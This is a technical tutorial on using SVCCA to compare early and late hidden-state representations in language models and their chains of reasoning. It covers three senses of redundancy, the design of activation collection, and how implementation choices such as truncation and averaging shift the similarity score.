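# Using SVCCA to compare a network's early and late representations, and when high similarity means redundancy

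## What is compared, and what redundancy could mean

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) measures how similar two sets of neural network activations are. The activations are the numbers that two parts of a network, or two separate networks, produce on the same inputs. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1, and it is high when weighted sums of one set closely track weighted sums of the other. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for image classifiers. Others have since applied it to language models, and in 2025 to the reasoning that such models write out before they answer. "Redundant" is a loose word for the later computation when a model's early and late states score as similar. The looseness matters in practice because engineers who believe a computation is redundant will cut layers out of a model or stop its reasoning early.

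### Hidden states and written reasoning

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, single digits), turns each token into a vector of a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

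Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which reworks each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there, so a running total builds up through the stack. Researchers call this total the residual stream. For any one token:

late state = early state + the outputs of all the layers in between

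The late state in this sum is not a linear function of the early one, as John Hewitt explains in the note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. The outputs of the layers in between depend non-linearly on the early state, because of the feed-forward parts and the normalisation steps that rescale each vector. Attention also mixes in other tokens. If early and late states are linearly related in some model, that is an empirical finding about the model, because the architecture does not guarantee it.

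Many models also write a chain of reasoning before they answer. A small problem from Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, will serve as the example here:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

After three worked examples, the models in that study write a chain that restates the equations and then continues B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6. Each equation can count as a reasoning step. Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, so the hidden states near the end of the chain can draw on the written 5.

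"Early" and "late" can therefore mean a lower and a higher layer at the same token, or a point in the question and a point in the chain at the same layer. Probe accuracy changes in both comparisons. Kudo and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict a given fact from hidden states, on 10,000 problems of this form. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the best probe at any point in the question predicted B correctly in 50.5% of test problems and A in 17.9%. Once the chain had begun, the figures were 100% and 97.4%. (Five of the other eight models scored exactly 17.8% for A before the chain, so that is probably the score a probe gets by always predicting the most common digit.) *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar rise across layers. At the equals sign of a written step, the accuracy of three of four kinds of probe in predicting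 the correct result rose with depth, reaching 80–90% in the best layers, while the plain linear probe did poorly at every layer.

### A layer as a subspace

To compare two such points, a researcher runs the model on many problems, records the hidden state at the same layer and token each time, and stacks the results in an activation matrix with one row per problem and one column per neuron. A row is the hidden state for one problem. SVCCA rests on looking down the columns instead. Raghu and colleagues define neuron *i* as the list of its responses over a dataset of *m* inputs,

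zᵢ = (zᵢ(x₁), …, zᵢ(xₘ)),

which is a single vector in *m*-dimensional space. In Raghu (2017), *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA*, the illustration is a neuron that sees 50 images and so becomes 50 numbers. A layer is then the subspace that its neurons' vectors span, meaning every list of *m* numbers that some weighted sum of the columns can produce. The definition ties everything to the dataset. On a thousand addition problems, a neuron that responds only to French verbs is close to a constant and contributes next to nothing to the subspace.

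*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) argues for comparing subspaces rather than individual neurons because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the neurons and adding constants. The next layer can therefore compute the same things from either of two groups of neurons that differ only by such an operation. In a transformer, a normalisation step usually comes before the weighted sums, so the argument holds only approximately.

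Individual neurons have no reliable counterparts in other networks. Shuffling a layer's neurons and rearranging the outgoing weights to match doesn't change what the network computes, so a neuron's position can't be used to match it across networks. Reordering the neurons to find the best matches doesn't solve the problem either. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then looked for the unit in one network most strongly correlated with each unit in another. In the first layer, the correlations of the best matches ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. The networks had learned many of the same subspaces but spanned them with different individual units.

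Matching individual neurons can miss that two layers span the same subspace. If an early layer has two uncorrelated, equally variable neurons, *u* and *v*, and a later layer has neurons *u* + *v* and *u* − *v*, every pairing of an early with a late neuron has a correlation of about 0.71 in absolute value. This suggests only a partial resemblance, yet either layer can be rebuilt exactly from the other. If the mixing is spread evenly over 100 neurons, every pairwise correlation drops to 0.1 in absolute value, but the subspace is still unchanged. Real networks also spread information across neurons. Raghu and colleagues restricted a 512-neuron layer of an image network to the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest and kept nearly all of its accuracy. Keeping 100 individual neurons gave lower accuracy than keeping 20 of those directions.

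Within one transformer, the position in the list does mean something, since every layer adds to the same running vector. But this helps mainly when comparing nearby layers. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) grouped the neurons of two language models, BERT and XLNet, by how strongly they correlated. About 95% of the groups stayed within a single layer or its neighbours. Distant layers require a measure that compares whole subspaces.

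SVCCA was an early measure of this kind for neural networks. Raghu and colleagues used it to show that the layers of image networks near the input settle first during training. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, applied it to a small recurrent language model and found that the model learned parts of speech before topic. They also found that two copies of the model with different random starts reached a score of only about 0.64, so 1 is not a realistic ceiling for comparisons across models. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Understanding Domain Learning in Language Models Through Subpopulation Analysis*, compared transformers trained on five categories of product review with transformers trained on one, and urged caution in applying a linear method to non-linear processes. In *Layer by Layer* (2024), they switched to centered kernel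 alignment (CKA), a rival measure, because SVCCA needs more data points than the hidden state has dimensions. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, used SVCCA to compare successive points of written reasoning. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes CKA as having largely superseded SVCCA for comparing networks with different random starts, and *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses CKA to compare the ends of reasoning steps with the internal vectors of models that reason without writing. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) still uses a variant of SVCCA.

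### Three claims under one word

Dalvi and colleagues hypothesised that "a high similarity entails (general) redundancy". In the same work, they also called a layer redundant for a task when a probe on that layer alone performed within 1% of a probe on all the layers together, and they pointed out that layers can pass this test without being alike. These are two different notions of redundancy, and for early and late states it helps to distinguish three.

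Linear re-expression is the claim that the late state is the early state in other coordinates. A single weight matrix W, used for every problem, maps the early activation matrix X to the late matrix Y, so that Y ≈ XW after subtracting each column's mean. Neighbouring layers often come close to this. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) reports a linear similarity of 0.99 between successive layers in several model families. Much of that similarity comes from the residual stream carrying the old vector forward, and the figure was lower for only what each layer adds. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 the best linear map accounts for 99.6% of the variance in one feed-forward block's output and only 22% in another's.

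Informational redundancy is the claim that the late state holds nothing relevant to the answer that a reader could not get from the early state. It is empty until one says who the reader is. In Shannon's theory of information, processing data can never increase what the data reveal about something else. The question "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3" already fixes the answer, so for a reader with unlimited computing power everything after the question is redundant, always. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the reader explicit. They choose a set V of permitted predictors and define the usable information that X gives about Y as

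I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V is the lowest average surprise (the negative log of the probability given to the true value) that any predictor in V can reach, without X in the first term and with it in the second. Their example is an encrypted message. Decrypting it adds no Shannon information and a great deal of usable information. In these terms, the late state is redundant if a reader who already has the early state predicts the answer no better once it has the late one too. For linear probes, the results of Kudo and colleagues count against redundancy, since A goes from about chance to 97%.

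However, a probe can fail to read information that is present. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, looked in Qwen2.5-7B for a digit that the model had merely copied from a word problem. At the last token of the prompt, an ordinary probe scored no more than 0.52 after 45,000 training questions, while a probe that compared prompts differing only in that digit scored 0.86.

A layer or reasoning step is removable if deleting it leaves the model's answer unchanged. This depends on how the rest of the model functions without it, so removability can be determined only by intervening on the model.

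The arithmetic problem shows that one of these claims can hold while another fails. Suppose that the early state stores the 2 and the 3 as plain magnitudes, each along its own direction. (Real models may store numbers less conveniently, since Merin's copied digits did not behave like magnitudes.) Their sum is a weighted sum of the two, so a late state that holds 5 is a linear re-expression of the early state. A linear probe could have read the 5 from the early state, so informational redundancy also holds for that probe. But if later layers read B from one particular direction, deleting the layer that puts it there will make the answer wrong. If the equation were B = 2 × 3 instead, a late state that holds 6 would not be a linear re-expression, because a product is not a weighted sum. Informational redundancy would still hold for a probe that can multiply.

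A step can also be removable when probes can't reliably recover its result before the chain begins. Probes recovered B in only half of the problems at that point, but if an experimenter deletes "B = 5" from the chain, the model may still reach A = 6 by adding the 2 and the 3 at a later token.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that replacing the last block of Mistral 7B with a linear map raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 1.71. Replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151, because each replacement changed the inputs on which the next linear fit depended. A linear map also still performs a computation, so replacing even one block with it is different from deleting the block.

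Readable information may also go unused. Merin had the model answer problems of the kind Kudo and colleagues had used, without a chain. A probe at the last prompt token read B at up to 0.58. Merin then replaced the whole hidden states, at every layer, of the five tokens between B's equation and the token before the answer with those from a partner problem. If those states carried B to the answer, the answer should have changed to fit the partner's B. This happened in 0.2–0.3% of pairs, against 88–90% when Merin replaced the states at the token of one of the numbers being added. A weak early trace of the final answer remains possible, since the swap produced the partner's answer in 8% of the pairs whose answers differed.

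SVCCA computes its score from correlations between recorded activations, without specifying an answer or a reader and without deleting anything. The question is which of the three claims a high score between early and late states can still support: linear re-expression, informational redundancy or removability.

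## Collecting activations that can be compared

SVCCA can produce a score for any two tables with the same number of rows, but whether the score is meaningful depends on what each row represents, where a reasoning step ends, and which token supplies the hidden state. Some of these choices can change the score even when the model's reasoning stays the same.

### Pairing the rows

SVCCA correlates columns, so row *i* of the early matrix and row *i* of the late matrix must come from the same problem. The order of the problems doesn't matter as long as it is the same in both matrices. If a script sorts one matrix by length but not the other, the score falls to roughly what unrelated matrices would get, however similar the states are.

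A single chain of reasoning doesn't supply such rows. Take the chain for A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, and suppose that a researcher puts the tokens of its first half in one matrix and those of its second half in the other. The matrices have the same shape and the software returns a number, but nothing connects the fourth token of the first half with the fourth token of the second. The chain has one early state and one late state to offer, which makes one row. Ten thousand problems, each cut at the same two relative points, make ten thousand rows. (How many rows are enough depends on the number of columns.)

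Comparing two layers is easier because every token has a state at both. A chain of 300 tokens gives 300 matched rows, but these amount to fewer than 300 independent observations because neighbouring tokens share most of their context.

Raghu and colleagues faced the same problem with image networks, where each neuron is applied to many patches of an image. When they compared one layer at two stages of training, the patches corresponded, so each patch could be a row. Patches in different layers had no natural correspondence, so each row had to be a whole image. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) divided a long running text into windows of 20 tokens. They put the activations for the first token of every window in one matrix, those for the second in another, and so on, then compared each matrix with the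 final one. Row *i* always came from window *i*. This suits ordinary text, but a window in the middle of a chain of reasoning contains neither the beginning nor the end of the chain.

Rows can also be layers. In *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025), each matrix has 24 rows, one for each layer of the model, and three columns of attention scores. The SVCCA score of 0.73 between English and Chinese sentences therefore compares how attention changes from layer to layer. It isn't comparable to a score computed from matrices whose rows are problems.

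### Where a step ends

The simplest rule is to cut at fixed percentages of the generated tokens, as Afzal and colleagues did. Every chain then has the same number of cuts, whatever its length or layout. But the cuts are placed without regard to meaning, and one example printed in their paper stops partway through a word, at "in each grad". If the model begins by restating the question, it may also have done much less than half of the work after half of the tokens.

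Splitting text by meaning requires a definition of a step, and *TRACES* (2026) finds no consensus on one. Sentences are often too small, since a single step in a mathematical argument can take several. Most researchers split at blank lines, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), but this works less well for models that use single line breaks. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends blank lines because they often matched intuitive subgoals in a large human-annotated dataset, but acknowledges that validation "remains limited". Another language model can do the splitting, but its boundaries may change from run to run. It may also alter the text while copying it, in which case the steps no longer line up with the recorded states.

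Simple rules can split a chain of thought into nearly the same steps as a language model does. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a parser that looks for transition words such as "Now". On 545 chains, 91.5% of the parser's steps matched GPT-5 Mini's, and nearly all the others combined steps that GPT-5 Mini had separated. Each model needs its own list of transition words.

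A researcher can also tell the model to number its steps. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) did this with three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics problems. Numbering makes the boundaries easy to find, but the format affects the states. Without the instruction, the instruction-tuned version still numbered its steps in 64.5% of responses, and used paragraphs, lists or a single block in the rest. The CKA between states from the two prompts was only about 0.48. Mixing layouts in one matrix can raise the score. For example, if a third of the chains are in paragraphs at both the early and the late cut, both matrices contain the same contrast between layouts, which makes them more similar. Using one layout avoids this, and subtracting each layout's mean removes the average difference.

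Chains also differ in how many meaningful steps they have. In the same study, the instruction-tuned model averaged 4.5 steps and the version trained on reasoning averaged 6.9. To compare step 2 with step 6, a researcher has to drop every problem with fewer than six steps from both matrices. The remaining problems are harder than average, since accuracy was 96% on two-step chains and 68% on seven-step ones. Comparing the first step with the last keeps every problem with at least two steps, but the last step may be the third in one chain and the ninth in another.

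Some researchers put the steps on a common scale. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) merges neighbouring steps when a chain has more than 100, and *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) tests chains of more than 30 steps at about 30 evenly spaced boundaries. For SVCCA, a reasonable compromise is to cut at the step boundary nearest to each chosen percentage. Short chains then allow only a few cuts, because two percentages that land on the same boundary give identical states.

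Some models reason without writing, by passing their hidden states through the same block of layers repeatedly. Each pass can count as a step, so there is no text to segment, and the activation rows match token by token. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) reports CKA scores for such a model. Steps 0 and 1 were nearly identical (0.996), and steps 2 to 6 scored at least 0.907 with one another, but scores between the two groups were about 0.33 to 0.65.

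Tokens that have gone through the same number of passes may not have made the same progress. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that in the looped model Huginn, some tokens' states stop changing much earlier than others', with little relation to their position in the text. Once a state has stopped changing, every later pass looks the same, so a high similarity score is guaranteed and uninformative. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) proves this and tests 64 looped models. All of them were perfect on problems like those in training, but on longer problems they ranged from complete failure to complete success. Similarity between passes had no clear relation to which models succeeded. The comparison should therefore cover only the passes before the states stop changing. It should also use the same layer of the block each time, because different layers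 can settle on different states, as *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows.

### Which token to read

A language model has a hidden state for every token but none for a step as a whole, so the researcher has to pick one token's state or combine several. Recording the states for all tokens takes little extra work. Sun and colleagues let the model write its full response, then fed the question and response back through it in one pass and saved every layer's state at every token. Each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so these are the same states the model had while writing, and the same pass can be used wherever the response is cut.

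The last token of a step is a common choice because its state can draw on everything written so far, but the model also uses that state to predict the next token. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a method for finding the faulty step in an AI agent's work was right 39% of the time in one test when it averaged the states over each step, and 29% when it used only the last token. The paper's explanation is that the final token "mostly reflects what comes next". *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) also reports a clear loss from using the last token alone. Both results concern finding errors, so they are only indirect evidence about similarity scores. Information about what comes next will lower the similarity score if it differs from problem to problem and has no counterpart at the other cut.

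In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) give more direct evidence for averaging. They had Qwen3-14B write 128 tokens about each of 1,024 image captions, then used CKA to compare its states with an image model's states for the pictures. The mean over the generated tokens matched the image model's states better than any single token did. Adding random noise to the mean weakened the match, but had no such effect after they shuffled the pictures and captions, so averaging seems to help only where there is a real relation to find. The pattern over the course of a chain disappeared when a different model read the text, so the states should come from the model that wrote it.

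The mean should cover one step only. A running mean over everything written so far puts the early tokens into both matrices, and this raises the score by arithmetic alone. Even if every token's state were independent of every other's, the running mean at a fraction *f* of the chain would have a correlation of √*f* with the mean over the whole chain. That is 0.71 at the halfway point and 0.95 at 90%. A mean within one step has a milder bias, which *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) works out. If each token adds something to the state that came before, then in a step of *L* tokens the *k*-th addition gets the weight

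1 − (*k* − 1)/*L*,

so the first counts fully and the last counts for only 1/*L*. A result that appears at the very end of a step barely enters its mean.

Another option is to read the state at a marker that is the same in every chain. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, read it at the markers where a model's thinking starts and ends, and at several percentages of the way through. They trained probes on these states to predict whether the model would call an external tool. The probes were very accurate just before the thinking began and again at its end, but less so about 5% of the way through. Two "early" states can therefore be quite different even if they are only a few tokens apart.

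Most chains have no such markers in the middle. A researcher could append the same short phrase at every cut and read the state at its last token. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* appends the opening of an answer line to partial chains to make the model commit to an answer. With such a phrase, the token would be the same at every cut, but the model's state just before answering may differ from its state mid-reasoning.

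### What else affects the score

Every cut in a chain follows the same question. In a mixed set of problems, geometry questions differ from probability questions at both 10% and 100% of the chain, and this alone correlates the two matrices. Recording only generated tokens doesn't prevent this, since those tokens still attend to the question. An early cut may even fall where the model is repeating the question, a phase that Wang and colleagues observed in Qwen3-14B. Using problems built from one template, like the arithmetic example, reduces the effect because only the numbers differ. Recording the state at the end of the question, before any reasoning, also helps. If that state and the halfway state are equally similar to the final state, the score does not reflect whatever the first half of the chain added. Statistical corrections for shared inputs also exist.

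The token at the cut matters too, because the residual stream starts from that token's own vector. If the cuts fall on arbitrary words, each matrix contains variation that the other lacks, and the score drops. If every cut falls on a full stop, the token's contribution is much the same in every row, and centering (subtracting each column's mean) removes most of it. Morcos and colleagues saw a related effect in a recurrent language model. States at different positions in ordinary text had little linear similarity. Repeating the same input near the start of a text made the states highly similar, but repeating it after a long stretch of varied text had much less effect.

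Multiple-choice problems often end in an answer letter. The late matrix then varies with the letter, which lowers the score unless the early states already predict the letter. Reading the state just before the answer avoids this.

Truncation probably raises the similarity between early and late states. If the software stops the model after a fixed number of tokens, as it did in the study by Afzal and colleagues, some chains break off in mid-sentence. Their last recorded state comes from the middle of the reasoning, so it is likely to resemble earlier states more than the state at a finished answer would. Problems with long solutions reach the limit more often, so a difference in scores between two datasets may come from the limit. Raising the limit is the best remedy. Dropping the truncated chains also works, but it removes many of the harder problems, so it is worth computing the score both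 with and without the truncated chains.

Token position is harder to control for. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear probes to tell which tenth of a chain a token came from. The best probe was right 35.9% of the time, against 10% for guessing, but they caution that it may have relied partly on token position and typical length. Taking activations at fixed percentages of each chain doesn't remove this signal. The halfway and final cuts fall at tokens 100 and 200 in a 200-token chain, and at 300 and 600 in a 600-token chain, so the two positions are perfectly correlated across problems. If the states encode position linearly, SVCCA will find a direction with a correlation near 1 that is unrelated to content. One such direction among hundreds hardly changes the average, but length also tends to vary with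 difficulty and topic. A researcher can restrict the comparison to chains of similar length, or subtract from every column the part that length predicts.

### What to report

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares 14 models, is a good example to follow. It specifies centered activations from the last input token, gives confidence intervals and significance tests for its CKA scores, and uses SVCCA as a check. For a comparison of early and late states, a report should give:

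- the number of examples, what one row stands for, and how many examples were left out and why
- the layer, and whether the states come from before or after normalisation
- the token position, or the exact span of tokens behind each mean
- the step rule, in enough detail for others to apply it, and how many steps the chains had
- the centering, and whether it used one mean for all rows or a separate mean for each dataset or layout
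- the limit on output length, and the share of truncated outputs in each dataset
- the prompt, including any format it imposed on the reasoning

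## Computing the SVCCA score

SVCCA finds the directions in which each activation matrix varies most, then measures how closely the two sets of directions line up. Implementations of SVCCA keep different numbers of directions and average in different ways, so the same activations can get quite different scores.

### The steps

Let X be the early matrix and Y the late one, each with *n* rows, one per problem. In the usual form of the method, a researcher does the following:

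1. Subtract each column's mean from that column, in both matrices.
2. Take the singular value decomposition of each matrix, X = U_X S_X V_Xᵀ and Y = U_Y S_Y V_Yᵀ. The columns of U_X are directions in the early subspace. Each is a list of *n* numbers with length 1, at right angles to all the others. The diagonal of S_X holds the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, and the variance along direction *i* is proportional to sᵢ². V_X gives the share of each neuron in each direction.
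3. Keep the first p_X columns of U_X, where p_X is the smallest number that satisfies s₁² + … + s²_{p_X} ≥ 0.99 × (the sum of all the sᵢ²). Choose p_Y for the late matrix in the same way.
4. Multiply the two sets of kept columns to get a small matrix, M = U_X′ᵀ U_Y′. Its singular values ρ₁ ≥ … ≥ ρ_r are the canonical correlations, and there are r = min(p_X, p_Y) of them.
5. Average them: SVCCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_r) / r.

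The third step is there because many low-variance directions in neural networks are mostly noise, according to Raghu and colleagues. They also showed that for convolutional image layers, whose matrices can be extremely wide, a Fourier transform of each channel splits the calculation into small blocks that a computer can solve exactly.

The original code, Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), requires one row per neuron and one column per example, the reverse of the layout used here. If a matrix is entered the wrong way round, the program treats examples as neurons.

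### Why a product of two bases gives the correlations

CCA finds the weighted sum of the early neurons and the weighted sum of the late neurons that correlate most strongly. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the pairs already found, and so on. Orthonormal bases (sets of perpendicular directions of length 1) make it possible to find all the pairs with a single decomposition instead of a search over combinations of weights.

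The correlation between two centered lists of numbers is the cosine of the angle between them. If both have length 1, it is simply their dot product. Let Q_X and Q_Y be orthonormal bases of the two subspaces. Every list of length 1 in the early subspace can be written as Q_X a, where the weights *a* also have length 1, and the same is true of Q_Y b in the late subspace. Therefore

corr(Q_X a, Q_Y b) = aᵀ Q_Xᵀ Q_Y b = aᵀ M b.

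The maximum value of aᵀMb is the largest singular value of M, reached when the weights *a* and *b* are the matching pair of singular vectors. For the next pair to be uncorrelated with the first, the new *a* must be perpendicular to the old *a*, and the new *b* to the old *b*. The maximum under these constraints is the second singular value, and the same argument gives the rest.

The canonical correlations are the cosines of the "principal angles" between the two subspaces. A correlation of 1 means the subspaces share a direction, and a correlation of 0 means the paired directions are at right angles. Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces*, developed accurate methods that compute these angles by first building an orthonormal basis for each subspace and then taking singular values.

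Textbooks often write the same matrix in terms of covariances, as Σ_XX^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_YY^(−1/2). The two forms agree because X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) is an orthonormal basis for the columns of X. The covariance form also shows a weakness of CCA. The inverse square root divides each direction by its standard deviation, so a direction with almost no variance is scaled up to match the largest one, and any error in it is scaled up too.

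Björck and Golub found that the sensitivity of the angles to small errors depends mainly on the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. If this ratio is a million, a relative error of one part in ten million could shift an angle by roughly a tenth of a radian. Language models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, which has much larger rounding errors than that. Dropping the directions with the smallest singular values lowers the ratio, so truncation removes noise and also makes the calculation more stable.

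### An example worked by hand

Take three centered lists of numbers, u₁, u₂ and u₃, each with length 1 and at right angles to the others. Let the early and late matrices have two neurons each:

X = (3u₁, u₂)

Y = (2u₁, 0.6u₂ + 0.8u₃)

For four problems, u₁ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1), u₂ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1) and u₃ = ½(1, −1, −1, 1) will do, which gives these activations:

| Problem | Early neuron 1 | Early neuron 2 | Late neuron 1 | Late neuron 2 |
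|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.7 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.1 |

(Four problems are far too few for a real comparison. Centered lists of four numbers form a three-dimensional space, in which any two planes share a line, so one correlation of 1 is inevitable. The calculation is the same for longer lists, where nothing forces this.)

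Centering changes nothing here because every column already sums to zero. It would matter if the neurons had large constant offsets, such as 100 in every row. Without centering, the largest direction in each matrix would then be nearly constant, and the matrices would seem to share a direction that doesn't distinguish one problem from another.

The singular value decomposition is also easy, since the columns of each matrix are already at right angles. The early directions are u₁ and u₂, with singular values 3 and 1. The late directions are u₁ and w = 0.6u₂ + 0.8u₃, with singular values 2 and 1. (The length of w is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.)

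Squaring the singular values gives the variances. The early directions account for 9/10 and 1/10 of the variance, and the late ones for 4/5 and 1/5. Neither matrix reaches 99% with a single direction, so truncation removes nothing.

The matrix M contains the dot products of early and late directions:

| | u₁ (late) | w (late) |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ (early) | 1 | 0 |
| u₂ (early) | 0 | 0.6 |

Its singular values are 1 and 0.6, and the score is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.80.

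A linear regression of Y on X recovers 87% of the late state's variance, so the SVCCA score of 0.8 is not the fraction that can be predicted from the early state. The regression recovers all 4 units of variance along u₁ and 0.36 of the one unit along w. The remaining 0.64 comes from u₃, which no weighted sum of the early neurons can produce. The score is lower than 87% because it counts both directions equally, although the first has four times the variance of the second in Y and nine times in X. PWCCA and CKA give larger directions more weight.

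### Why CCA alone is not enough

Raghu and colleagues justify the truncation step with three hypothetical subspaces. A has 50 dimensions. B has 200, of which 50 match A perfectly and 150 are noise. C also has 200, of which 50 match A, but its other 150 are useful. CCA gives 50 correlations of 1 both for A and B and for A and C, so the result doesn't show that A covers everything of value in B but only a quarter of C.

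If the noise in B has little variance, truncation removes it. B then keeps about 50 directions while C keeps 200, so this count distinguishes the two cases.

It does not become visible in the score. Both pairs still have 50 correlations of 1, and the smaller space in each pair has 50 dimensions, so both averages are 1. The same thing happens whenever the smaller space lies inside the larger one. If every early direction is also in the late subspace, projecting the early directions onto that subspace leaves them unchanged, so that

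M Mᵀ = Q_Xᵀ Q_Y Q_Yᵀ Q_X = Q_Xᵀ Q_X = I,

and every singular value of M is 1. In the worked example, deleting the second early neuron leaves X = (3u₁), which lies inside Y, and the score rises from 0.80 to 1.

This is a serious limitation when comparing early and late states, because SVCCA gives 1 whether A is the early state and C the late one, or the reverse. In the first case, the late state contains 150 useful directions that no weighted sum of the early neurons can produce. In the second, every late direction can be produced by such a sum. A researcher should therefore report p_X and p_Y next to the score.

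Truncation changes the score when both matrices contain noise. Suppose two 200-dimensional layers share 50 directions, and the other 150 in each are unrelated noise. Ignoring chance correlations, plain CCA finds 50 correlations of 1 and 150 of 0, which average to 0.25. If truncation removes the noise from both layers, the SVCCA score is 1.

A tutorial that accompanies the original code (online as notebook.community's *Introduction*) compares 500-neuron layers from two networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, using 10,000 test images. The mean over all 500 canonical correlations was 0.41. Keeping only the 20 highest-variance directions of each layer raised the mean to 0.73.

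### Choices that change the result

The 99% rule has two versions. In their main text, Raghu and colleagues keep enough directions to explain 99% of the variance, but the formula in their appendix applies the threshold to the sum of the unsquared singular values. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the variance version, and *Looking Inside LLMs* uses it.

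Squaring makes large singular values count for more, so the variance rule never keeps more directions than the appendix rule, and it can keep far fewer. Suppose a layer has one singular value of 100 and 99 singular values of 1. The first direction accounts for 10,000 of 10,099 units of variance, or 99.02%, so the variance rule keeps only that direction. The singular values add up to 199, and the appendix rule needs 99 of the 100 directions to reach 99% of that sum. Hidden states in language models often have a few directions with much higher variance than the rest, so the choice of rule can matter a great deal for them. Labels in code can also be wrong. The tutorial reports that 20 directions explain 51% of the variance, but its code adds up unsquared singular values, so the true share must be higher.

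Some implementations keep a fixed number of directions instead. Ecco, a code library for examining language models, lets the user set the number, and *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) always keeps ten. When both layers keep the same number of directions, neither subspace can be strictly inside the other, so a score of 1 means that the two kept subspaces are identical. But ten directions may cover nearly all of one layer's variance and only half of another's.

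The average also needs a denominator. Raghu and colleagues write it as the size of the smaller layer, which could mean the number of neurons before truncation. A 512-neuron layer that keeps 100 directions would then score only 100/512, or about 0.2, when compared with itself. They report nearly perfect scores between some neighbouring layers, so they probably divided by the number of directions kept. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, divide by the number kept, which is the sensible choice.

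Averaging only the highest correlations raises the score. In the digit example, the mean of the top 20 out of 500 plain CCA correlations was 0.96, compared with 0.73 for SVCCA on 20 directions. SVCCA selects directions by their variance within each matrix separately, while taking the top correlations selects directions because they match, which raises the score even for unrelated data. Spectre's *Comparator Svcca*, part of a software package for comparing models, keeps 99% of the variance but by default averages only five canonical correlations. If these are the five highest, two layers that share five directions out of 300 will score 1.

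The original code has a milder version of this problem. By default, its main function averages only the leading correlations that make up 98% of their total. For the two noisy 200-dimensional layers, this mean would be 1 even without truncation, because the 150 zeros are excluded. The tutorial avoids the problem by computing its own mean over the full list of correlations.

Another option is to square the correlations before averaging them, as *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* does. Kornblith and colleagues, who tested both versions, show that the mean square is the share of variance in one matrix's orthonormal basis that a linear regression on the other matrix explains. If the matrices differ in size, the basis is that of the smaller one. The mean square can't exceed the ordinary mean, because no correlation is above 1.

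*Looking Inside LLMs*, which compares attention heads (the separate units within a layer's attention part), adds up transformed correlations instead of averaging them:

S = Σ atanh(ρᵢ) = Σ ½ log((1 + ρᵢ)/(1 − ρᵢ)).

The Fisher transformation stretches the top of the correlation scale, so strongly correlated directions dominate the sum. A correlation of exactly 1 would make the sum infinite, so the paper caps each correlation just below 1. The result has no fixed maximum and tends to grow with the number of directions kept. This matters little in that paper, which uses the scores mainly to select the most similar quarter of all pairs of heads and to weight the links between them. But the scores can't be read on SVCCA's scale from 0 to 1.

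The worked example shows how much these choices can matter:

| Directions to keep | How to combine the correlations | Early, late directions kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of variance | mean | 2, 2 | 0.80 |
| 99% of variance | mean of squares | 2, 2 | 0.68 |
| 99% of variance | highest correlation only | 2, 2 | 1.00 |
| 99% of variance | Fisher sum, capped at 0.999 | 2, 2 | 4.49 |
| 85% of summed singular values | mean | 2, 2 | 0.80 |
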